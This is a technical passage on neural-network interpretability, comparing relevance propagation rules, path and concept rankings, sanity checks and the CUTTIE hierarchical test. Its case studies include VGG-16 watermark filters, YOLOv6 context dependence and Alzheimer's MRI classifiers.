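To show how severe this problem can be, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy pruning algorithm designed to find such solutions. At each step it removes the active unit with the smallest estimated effect, never an inactive one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10 percent of the units. About 69 percent of the units kept had originally been inactive.

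Their test of Distillation Guided Routing is a better guide to how often ordinary pruning fails than an algorithm designed to fail. This existing method multiplies each unit by an adjustable gate and penalises large gates. When every gate started at 1, about 8 percent of the selected units had originally been inactive. With random starting values, the pathways differed much more from the units that were active in the original run. The starting values contain no information about the image, so they should not affect which units count as critical.

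For the contribution-based pathways, Khakzar and colleagues scored units in two ways. The simpler score is the absolute value of a unit's activation times its gradient. In a ReLU network, this equals the absolute relevance under the basic rule, so their results apply directly to relevance rankings. The other score uses integrated gradients with 50 steps. Both give an inactive unit a score of zero. The two scores agreed more in later layers than in earlier ones, so the choice between them matters more for long paths.

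They also generated images that maximised the response while only the selected units could operate. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways recovered the figs even with 2 percent of the units. The pruned pathways mostly produced noise, except those from the gated method with every gate starting at 1.

Heatmaps built from the contribution-based pathways did better than heatmaps that applied the same two scores directly to pixels, including in a test that removes the most relevant pixels and retrains the network. Without retraining, the network might fail only because it has never seen images with missing pixels. These results are good evidence that the selected units respond to important parts of the image. But the tests remove pixels, not paths, so they do not show how much of the response the pathways preserve on their own.

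An insertion test should therefore report how many of the active units were inactive in the original run. Freezing every ReLU in its original on or off state would prevent the problem, but it would also make the test circular, because the frozen network is linear and the effect of removing a path would automatically equal its score under the basic rule.

### How rankings change with the rule

The next table lists scores for the four paths into c under three rules. The alpha-beta rule uses the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. The last column shows how much c falls when we cut each path.

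| Path | Basic | Positive-only | Alpha-beta | Fall in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1–a1–c | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3 |
| x2–a1–c | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| x2–a2–c | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| x1–a3–c | −1 | 0 | −4 | −1 |

If we sort by absolute value, the path through a3 ties for second place under the basic rule, comes last under the positive-only rule and is clearly second under the alpha-beta rule.

The alpha-beta scores include a correction from Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. The usual formula multiplies positive contributions by 2, and the negative ones bring the total back down. Units a1, a2 and a3 have no negative contributions, so their relevance would double on the way to the inputs, and the four path scores would add up to 8 instead of 4. The correction uses the positive-only rule at such units.

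Here the basic rule predicts the effect of every cut exactly, but it can do much worse in a deep network. Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules on VGG-16 by blurring patches of 200 photographs, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. The deletion score is the area between the curves for the two orders, so a useless map scores about zero. They also measured how similarly each rule orders the pixels for the network's top two classes, where 1 means the same order.

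| Rule | Deletion score | Similarity between classes | Share of the class score left at biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.053 | 0.76 | 92% |
| Positive-only | 0.431 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Alpha-beta | 0.431 | 1.00 | 32% |
| Random map | −0.001 | – | – |

The basic rule scores only slightly better than a random map, because its positive and negative values largely cancel within each patch. The positive-only rule scores far better, but it ranks the pixels almost identically for both classes. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that maps score well on this test when they cover the object. A path ranking could similarly succeed by finding strong paths that feed many concepts. Only a comparison with another concept's paths would reveal this.

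Despite these results, the basic rule may still work for paths between hidden units. When Dreyer and colleagues removed channels instead of pixels, the epsilon rule, a close relative of the basic rule, beat the positive-only rule on all four of their models. Presumably, the noise builds up as relevance is passed down to the pixels. How the rules compare also depends on the network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier, the basic rule and a corrected positive-only rule both scored 0.216 in Gibaru and Nyiri's test.

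The basic rule can also be unstable. If a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, changing the second to −5.1 switches the unit off. Both paths through it then score zero, although its activation falls by only 0.1. Gibaru and Nyiri added tiny random noise to 40 photographs and found that the basic rule's heatmap typically changed by 1.5 percent, compared with 0.06 percent for the positive-only rule. Averaging path scores over slightly altered inputs should reduce this instability.

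The way software divides a network into layers can affect a ranking. Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, rescales and shifts each channel. After training, the scale and shift are constant, so we can merge them into the preceding convolution's weights and bias without changing the network's output.

Suppose a convolution adds contributions of 1 and −3 to get −2, and batch normalisation then adds 5, giving 3. After the two layers are merged, the unit has contributions of 1 and −3 and a bias of 5. The positive-only rule passes one sixth of the relevance to the first lower unit and the rest to the bias. Without merging, the normalisation layer has an input of −2 and a bias of 5, so all the relevance goes to the bias and no path continues below it. The basic rule gives the first unit one third of the relevance in both cases. Merging the layers first makes the other rules divide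 relevance according to what the lower units contributed to the final sum.

### What optimal transport settles

Gibaru and Nyiri also give the LRP rules a common mathematical basis. They treat relevance as a flow that runs backwards through the network. Relevance must be conserved at every hidden unit, and the total flow must equal the output score. Among all flows that meet these constraints, they look for the one closest to a reference, which assigns a number ρᵢⱼ to each connection based on the forward pass.

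They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions are the same. For non-negative flows, the quantity to minimise is

Σⱼ Rⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the fraction of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i, and qᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ / Σₖ ρₖⱼ is the corresponding fraction in the reference. References with negative values need absolute values and an extra condition on the signs. The minimum is zero, and the only flow that reaches it uses the reference's fractions at every unit:

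Rᵢ←ⱼ = (ρᵢⱼ / Σₖ ρₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Using the contributions zᵢⱼ as the reference gives the basic rule, and using only the positive contributions gives the positive-only rule. These rules divide the relevance of c differently, but both reach a minimum of zero, so the minimisation gives no basis for choosing between their rankings. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees that the result is faithful to the network.

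The derivation shows that a given reference determines a unique flow, and that this flow conserves relevance. It also led to a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the flow with the reference connection by connection instead of comparing fractions at each unit. Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP sends 4 through the first unit, while the Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33 because it also uses the equal contributions in the lower layer.

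However, the Sinkhorn result depends on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units. If we multiply the first unit's activation by 9 and divide its outgoing weight by 9, LRP still sends 4 through that unit, but the Sinkhorn rule sends 4.29. Despite its mathematical basis, the Sinkhorn rule was not more accurate in practice. On VGG-16, its deletion score was only 0.329, and it took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for the positive-only rule.

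The same framework shows which channels carry the relevance of an image region. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, half the relevance from the animal's head typically passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Gibaru and Nyiri note that this describes how relevance flows under one propagation rule and is not a causal test. Testing whether the network needs those 24 channels would require removing them.

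### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced another kind of test, which replaces trained weights with random ones. If an explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the replaced weights had learned. The cascading version starts at the output and randomises one more layer at each step. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others.

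Many LRP rules do badly in the cascading test. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of the positive-only heatmap, as expected if the rule had converged to rank one. Zheng and colleagues' theory predicts the same insensitivity. In one example from *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the outline of a bird remained visible in the LRP heatmap after several blocks of layers were randomised, while a variant labelled CLRP removed much of it.

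Binder and colleagues argue that the randomisation test can detect a complete failure but cannot rank methods. The usual similarity measure scores random noise best, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. In their experiments, LRP and guided backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients in a deletion test on 1,000 images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that some results depend on how one draws the random weights.

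A faithful explanation should also stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of VGG-16 above the twelfth, the explanation still marked a lake in one photograph as irrelevant, because the intact lower layers had hardly responded to it. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer barely changed the class scores, since most of the signal bypassed that layer through a skip connection. The heatmap therefore correctly stayed almost the same.

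The cascading test randomises weights from the output layer down, but scores for paths into a hidden concept c start from c's activation. Randomising the layers above c cannot and should not change these scores. The test should instead randomise the weights on the paths themselves.

Even then, a ranking may stay partly the same after randomisation because some units are more active than others. In the small network, a1 has an activation of 2 and a2 has 1. If we draw their weights into c from the same normal distribution centred on zero, a1 will have the larger absolute contribution about 70 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of units. We should repeat the randomisation many times and check whether the trained network's ranking differs from what activations alone would produce.

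### A test with people

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether concept relevance propagation helps people notice what a model relies on. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and decided whether the border had affected the prediction.

The study ran in September 2022 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and required no knowledge of AI. Each method had its own group of 25 people. In the table, true positives are cases where people correctly said the border mattered, and true negatives are cases where they correctly said it didn't. Guessing would give 50 percent for both.

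| Method | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The other two groups used plain LRP and SHAP, another attribution method. Grad-CAM had the second-best results overall. Its users often noticed when the border mattered, but did little better than chance at recognizing when it didn't. People using concept relevance propagation still wrongly thought the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

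Confidence predicted accuracy poorly. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77 percent, but the least accurate. Those who used concept relevance propagation were almost as confident, at 76 percent, but rated their explanations the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some of them.

The participants knew about the border in advance, which made the task easier than finding an unknown flaw. Achtibat and colleagues also chose the group size so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps is more informative than the significance tests. Concept relevance propagation came with example images for each concept, while the other methods showed only heatmaps, and the examples alone may account for part of the advantage. The study measured how useful the explanations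 were to people. No participant judged a ranking of paths, and people could find an explanation useful even if the paths behind it were wrong.

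## What the rankings show about where concepts are located

A ranking of the paths into channel 274 makes it tempting to conclude that VGG-16 keeps its concept of fur there. Whether this follows depends on what we mean by "where". The word can refer to:

- the part of the input in which the network finds the concept
- the layer from which someone could read the concept out
- the units that encode the concept
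- the route by which the network builds and uses the concept

Relevance measures what the model uses, so it can directly address where a concept's evidence lies in the input and which route through the network is involved. A conditional heatmap locates a channel's evidence in the input, although it may not show what the channel detects there. For a photograph of a koala, Achtibat and colleagues found four highly relevant channels whose heatmaps all highlighted the animal's face. Three of the channels might respond to both the fur and the eye, and even example images did not make their function clear. Path scores describe the route from the input to the concept or from the concept to the output, but only if that route is among the candidates.

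Relevance cannot identify the layer at which a concept becomes available. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one of them is on". The hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output is h1 + h2. The concept is much easier to read from the hidden layer, where adding the two units is enough, than from the inputs, where no threshold on a weighted sum can recognise it. But when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the relevance is 1 at the output, at h1 and at x1. Conservation keeps the total the same in every layer, so the total cannot show where the concept became easier to read. Researchers usually investigate this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from one layer's activations.

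Relevance also only partly shows which units encode a concept. Suppose we add a unit e to the small network. It copies x2 but has a weight of zero into both outputs, so its relevance is always zero even though it encodes x2 perfectly. Suppose we also add a unit f that has an activation of 3 for every input and a weight of 1 into "dog". Its relevance is always 3, although its activation carries no information about the input.

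### Watermarks and buttons in VGG-16

Achtibat and colleagues used relevance to find several filters for one concept, the watermark on a photograph of a safe. All the filters they ranked for it are in the tenth of 13 convolutional layers. Example images chosen by activation suggested that the top filters responded to white strokes. Examples chosen by relevance showed, more specifically, white strokes in written characters.

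Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network could still recognise the safe without the 20 most relevant filters because it also relied on legitimate features. Some of the layer's other 492 filters may also have encoded part of the watermark. Painting over the watermark in the photograph would help to distinguish between these explanations. If this lowered the score for "safe" much more than zeroing the 20 filters did, the remaining filters were probably still responding to the watermark.

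Achtibat and colleagues then started from filter 361 and looked for the classes to which it contributed most. They found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and heatmaps conditioned on the filter confirmed that it was responding to the lettering. They suggest correcting only the affected classes, because the filter also helps the network recognise pumas and spiders' webs, and deleting it might make the network worse at this. That harm is predicted from relevance, and zeroing the filter on photographs of pumas would test it directly.

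The name "watermark filter" is also questionable. "Thin white lines" would cover the lettering, the whiskers and the web, so the filter would have one meaning with several uses. Relevance can show that several classes share the filter, but it can't show which name is better.

The four button channels raise the opposite problem, because they look like copies of one concept. Achtibat and colleagues found them by clustering channels with similar activation maps. For each pair of channels, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two maps, first on one channel's example images and then on the other's, and averaged the results. Channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 in the last convolutional layer were in the same cluster.

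High similarity on this measure means only that two channels respond in the same places. If one channel has activations of 0, 4 and 4 at three positions and another has 0, 5 and 3, their cosine similarity is 0.97. Their weights into "remote control" could still be 1 and −1, which would give them relevances of 8 and −8. Someone who merged them into a single "button" concept would get a total relevance of zero and might conclude that buttons did not matter.

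Similarly, in VGG-16, the channels for round buttons and the channel for keyboard layouts had relevances of opposite sign. Channel 446 was active on both the "laptop" and "remote control" images but received almost no relevance for either class. It was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Achtibat and colleagues show only one image per class, so it is unclear how common these opposite signs are.

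### Concepts outside the object

The network's evidence for a class is sometimes in the wrong part of the image. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 classified as "swimming trunks". The most relevant channels responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and to the water, but none seemed to respond to the trunks.

In their 2023 work on segmentation and object detection, Dreyer and colleagues measured this kind of dependence with a context score. For each concept, they calculated the share of positive relevance in the conditional heatmap that fell outside the object, then averaged it over images. A heatmap with 6 units of positive relevance on a boat and 2 in the surrounding water would score 0.25. For detectors, "outside" means outside the bounding box, so the score does not count relevance on background inside the box as context.

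The same concept can score very differently for different classes. One channel of YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture, which occurs in the water around boats but also in blankets and birds' feathers. Whether a channel encodes background therefore also depends on the class.

To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours, or blended them together, and recorded how much each concept's relevance changed. If relevance fell from 4 to 1, the background sensitivity was 3/4. A good context score is high for the concepts that are most sensitive to the background. The table compares scores based on different maps. The error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between context score and sensitivity, shown with its range across four models.

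| Map behind the context score | Correlation with sensitivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 0.69 | 16–20 |
| Relevance within the channel | 0.67 | 17–22 |
| Activation within the channel | 0.65 | 36–48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 19–27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 23–28 |

Activations ordered the concepts almost as well as relevance did, but they greatly overestimated the role of the background. This is because activations are not specific to one object, as the giraffe example showed. The test somewhat favours relevance, since it defines sensitivity as a change in relevance.

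The experiments that changed the detector's output are stronger evidence. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6 used channels for dog features when it detected frisbees. When they painted over the dog in one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent on average in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. This confirms that the channels carry some of the dog's influence. The modest drop suggests that much of that influence may reach the score through other channels, although a missed detection in one image is hard to compare with an average fall in score.

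The detector relied on people to detect surfboards more than the reverse. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appeared with a person, while only 5 percent of people appeared with a surfboard. Accordingly, zeroing the "person" channels had the larger effect, and in some images zeroing only three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

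In medicine, researchers can compare the location of relevance with what they already know about a disease. Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, trained a network to distinguish 117 patients with probable Alzheimer's disease from 219 healthy controls, using 226 scans from each group. The scans measured R2*, an MRI signal decay rate that rises with the concentration of iron in grey matter. Earlier studies had found that iron accumulates in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, in people with Alzheimer's, so the researchers could check whether relevance was concentrated there.

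The researchers trained 30 versions of the network, which averaged 75.6 percent balanced accuracy, and analysed the one that did best on the validation data. Its last convolutional layer has only eight channels, and they treated each one as a concept. For each channel, they averaged the conditional heatmaps for patients and for controls, then subtracted one average from the other.

Relevance for every concept was highest in or next to the basal ganglia. The researchers also measured R2* there without using the network and found higher values in patients. The table compares these measurements with the relevance of the most important concept.

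| Basal ganglia | Controls, median | Patients, median | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2*, left | 29.00 | 30.76 | 0.006 |
| R2*, right | 29.21 | 30.62 | 0.002 |
| Relevance of concept 1, left | 0.0129 | 0.0077 | below 0.001 |
| Relevance of concept 1, right | 0.0258 | 0.0271 | 0.974 |

R2* differed on both sides, but the relevance of concept 1 differed only on the left. In the left pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, R2* was nearly the same in both groups, but the relevance of concept 1 was much higher in controls. A difference in relevance therefore does not directly reflect a difference in tissue, because relevance also depends on how the network combines the signal with everything else in the scan.

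The agreement with known anatomy makes the network's behaviour more plausible, but part of that agreement could have come from the method. The researchers rewarded the network during training for relevance inside the brain and accepted only models with at least 95 percent of their relevance there, so the near absence of relevance outside the brain results from how they trained and selected the models. The reward did not favour the basal ganglia over other parts of the brain, but R2* is much higher there than in the hippocampus (about 16) or the thalamus (about 20), and the researchers used the positive-only rule, which tends to reproduce strong features of the input. A network with random weights might also highlight the basal ganglia, and testing one would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

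*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, shows why a plausible location is not enough. It used 990 ordinary structural scans of patients and 990 of controls. Researchers often remove the skull from such scans before training, so that only the brain remains. Accuracy was 81.6 percent with the skull removed and 71.1 percent with it included.

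They then turned the skull-stripped images into pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removed most of the texture of grey and white matter. The network still reached between 78.1 and 81.6 percent. Together with the heatmaps, this result suggests that the network relied mainly on volume and on the brain outline created by skull-stripping. The 2025 study describes the outline as a shortcut, but it may be a partly legitimate one, because the outline also changes when a brain shrinks. Heatmaps alone could have shown that the edge of the brain mattered, but the altered images were needed to show that texture hardly did.

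### Testing which units carry information

The cases so far start from relevance and then look for other evidence. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) instead introduces CUTTIE, a statistical test for whether units carry information about the outcome that a network was trained to predict. If we tested 352 units separately at the usual 5 percent level, we would expect about 18 false positives if none of them carried any information. Units in the same layer are also strongly correlated, so it is hard to attribute the information to any one of them.

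CUTTIE handles both problems by testing groups before individuals:

1. Keep the trained network fixed and give each unit a score for every input. The score is either the unit's strongest activation or its relevance for each class, calculated with concept relevance propagation.
2. On one sample of inputs, arrange the units of a layer in a tree, so that units with strongly correlated scores share a branch.
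3. On a fresh sample, test the whole layer, then its two main branches, and so on. Continue below a cluster only if the test finds information in it.

The null hypothesis for a cluster C is

Y ⊥ S_C | S_rest

Here Y is the measured outcome, S_C contains the scores of the units in C, and S_rest contains the scores of all other units in the layer. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The hypothesis is therefore that S_C adds no information about Y once S_rest is known.

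To test a unit, the procedure predicts both the outcome and the unit's score from the other units, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each input. If the outcome tends to be higher than predicted on the same inputs where the unit's score is also higher than predicted, the products will be positive on average. This is evidence that the unit adds information about the outcome that the other units don't provide.

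Smaller clusters have to meet a stricter standard. With M units in the layer and an overall error level of α, the procedure rejects the null hypothesis for C only if

p · M / |C| ≤ α

where p is the p-value and |C| is the number of units in the cluster. With eight units and α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of four needs 0.025, and a single unit needs 0.00625. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false rejection anywhere in the tree, to 5 percent. The guarantee requires valid p-values, which in turn require large samples and reasonably accurate predictions from the other units.

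If two units are nearly identical, neither adds much to the other, so the test may identify the pair but provide no basis for choosing between them. This is a reasonable result when a concept has no single location.

### Information and use

A simulation in *Localizing Predictive Concepts* shows how such a test differs from a relevance ranking. The network had 32 units, each of which detected one short DNA pattern. Half of the patterns affected the outcome. The network used 16 of its units, but only eight of these detected patterns that affected the outcome. The ranking picked the eight units with the highest average absolute relevance. The table gives the results for the basic version with at least 2,000 inputs.

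| Group of eight units | Test on activations | Test on relevance | Relevance ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and used | Found | Found | About half selected |
| Informative but unused | Found | Not found | Not selected |
| Used but uninformative | Not found | Not found | About half selected |
| Neither | Not found | Not found | Not selected |

Across 200 repetitions, the error rate of the tests stayed close to 5 percent, while the ranking selected at least one uninformative unit almost every time. The network used every unit the ranking selected, so the ranking was right about the network. It is wrong only if we read it as a list of units that carry information about the outcome.

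A positive test on relevance does not establish that a pattern causes the outcome. In another version, some uninformative patterns tended to occur together with informative patterns that the network ignored. Given enough data, the test also found the units for these uninformative patterns, which helped to predict the outcome only because they tended to occur with the patterns that affected it.

The researchers also applied CUTTIE to a network that reads 512-letter stretches of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible the DNA is in 12 types of embryonic cell. Accessibility matters because proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short DNA patterns known as motifs. A heatmap over DNA letters means little to a person, so it helps to know in advance which units to examine more closely.

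The procedure used relevance scores to select 112 of the 352 units in five convolutional layers, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5 percent. In the first layer, most selected units were specific to one cell type. In the second to fourth layers, related cell types, such as those of the nervous system, often shared units. The researchers then compared the patterns in the selected units' conditional heatmaps with a database of known motifs. Several matched motifs of transcription factors with a known role in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut.

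These matches are encouraging because the network was trained without any information about motifs. But the error rate applies only to the selection of units, not to their names. The data also don't fully meet the guarantee's assumptions. The 18,000 test sequences came from two chromosomes that the researchers had already used to choose the best version of the network, and neighbouring stretches of DNA may not be independent. The researchers also picked the sequences that differed most between cell types, so the result may not hold for ordinary DNA.

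CUTTIE tests for information about an outcome, which is not quite the same as testing for a named concept. For the watermark, we could replace the outcome with a label for whether each image has one. Testing activations would then show which filters carry information about watermarks that the other filters lack, including filters that don't contribute to recognising safes. This test needs many labelled images and doesn't measure the size of a contribution. Relevance would show how much each filter contributed to "safe" in a particular photograph, and needs only that image, but it cannot distinguish an informative filter from one that is always on.

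### Distribution, sharing and depth

The evidence that networks distribute concepts over several units is strongest for convolutional image classifiers. In VGG-16, several filters in one layer carried the watermark, and a direction that combined many channels captured the evidence for a class much better than the best single channel. The exact number of units is less certain because it depends on the propagation rule and the relevance cutoff. For example, the 112 zebrafish units are those that passed a strict test, and the other 240 may include units whose information was too weak or redundant to detect.

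There is also good evidence that different classes share units. Filter 361 contributes to classes as different as "safe" and "puma", and some units in the zebrafish network are used for several related cell types. In object detectors, channels for one object contribute to the detection of another, which interventions on frisbees and surfboards confirmed. Similar activations are much weaker evidence of sharing, as the button channels showed.

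The rankings give the least support to claims about which layer a concept is in. In VGG-16 and the zebrafish network, each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so any information that reaches the output must pass through every layer, and no single layer can be the only place where the network keeps a watermark. The "animal on branch" graph suggests how simpler concepts combine into a more complex one, but Achtibat and colleagues chose its layers in advance, so it cannot show at which layer a concept first appears. CUTTIE cannot show this either, because it compares units only within the same layer.

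The zebrafish network's architecture sets a firm lower limit on the depth at which a concept can be detected. A unit in the first layer can respond to a stretch of 21 letters, and units in the next four layers to 30, 40, 76 and 148. A unit before the fourth layer therefore cannot detect a combination of motifs that spans 60 letters, however high its relevance. Transformers have no comparable limit, because one attention head can combine tokens from opposite ends of a text in the first layer. Their residual stream also lets information skip the blocks of any layer, so a concept that is readable at layer 20 may have been there, unchanged, since layer 3.
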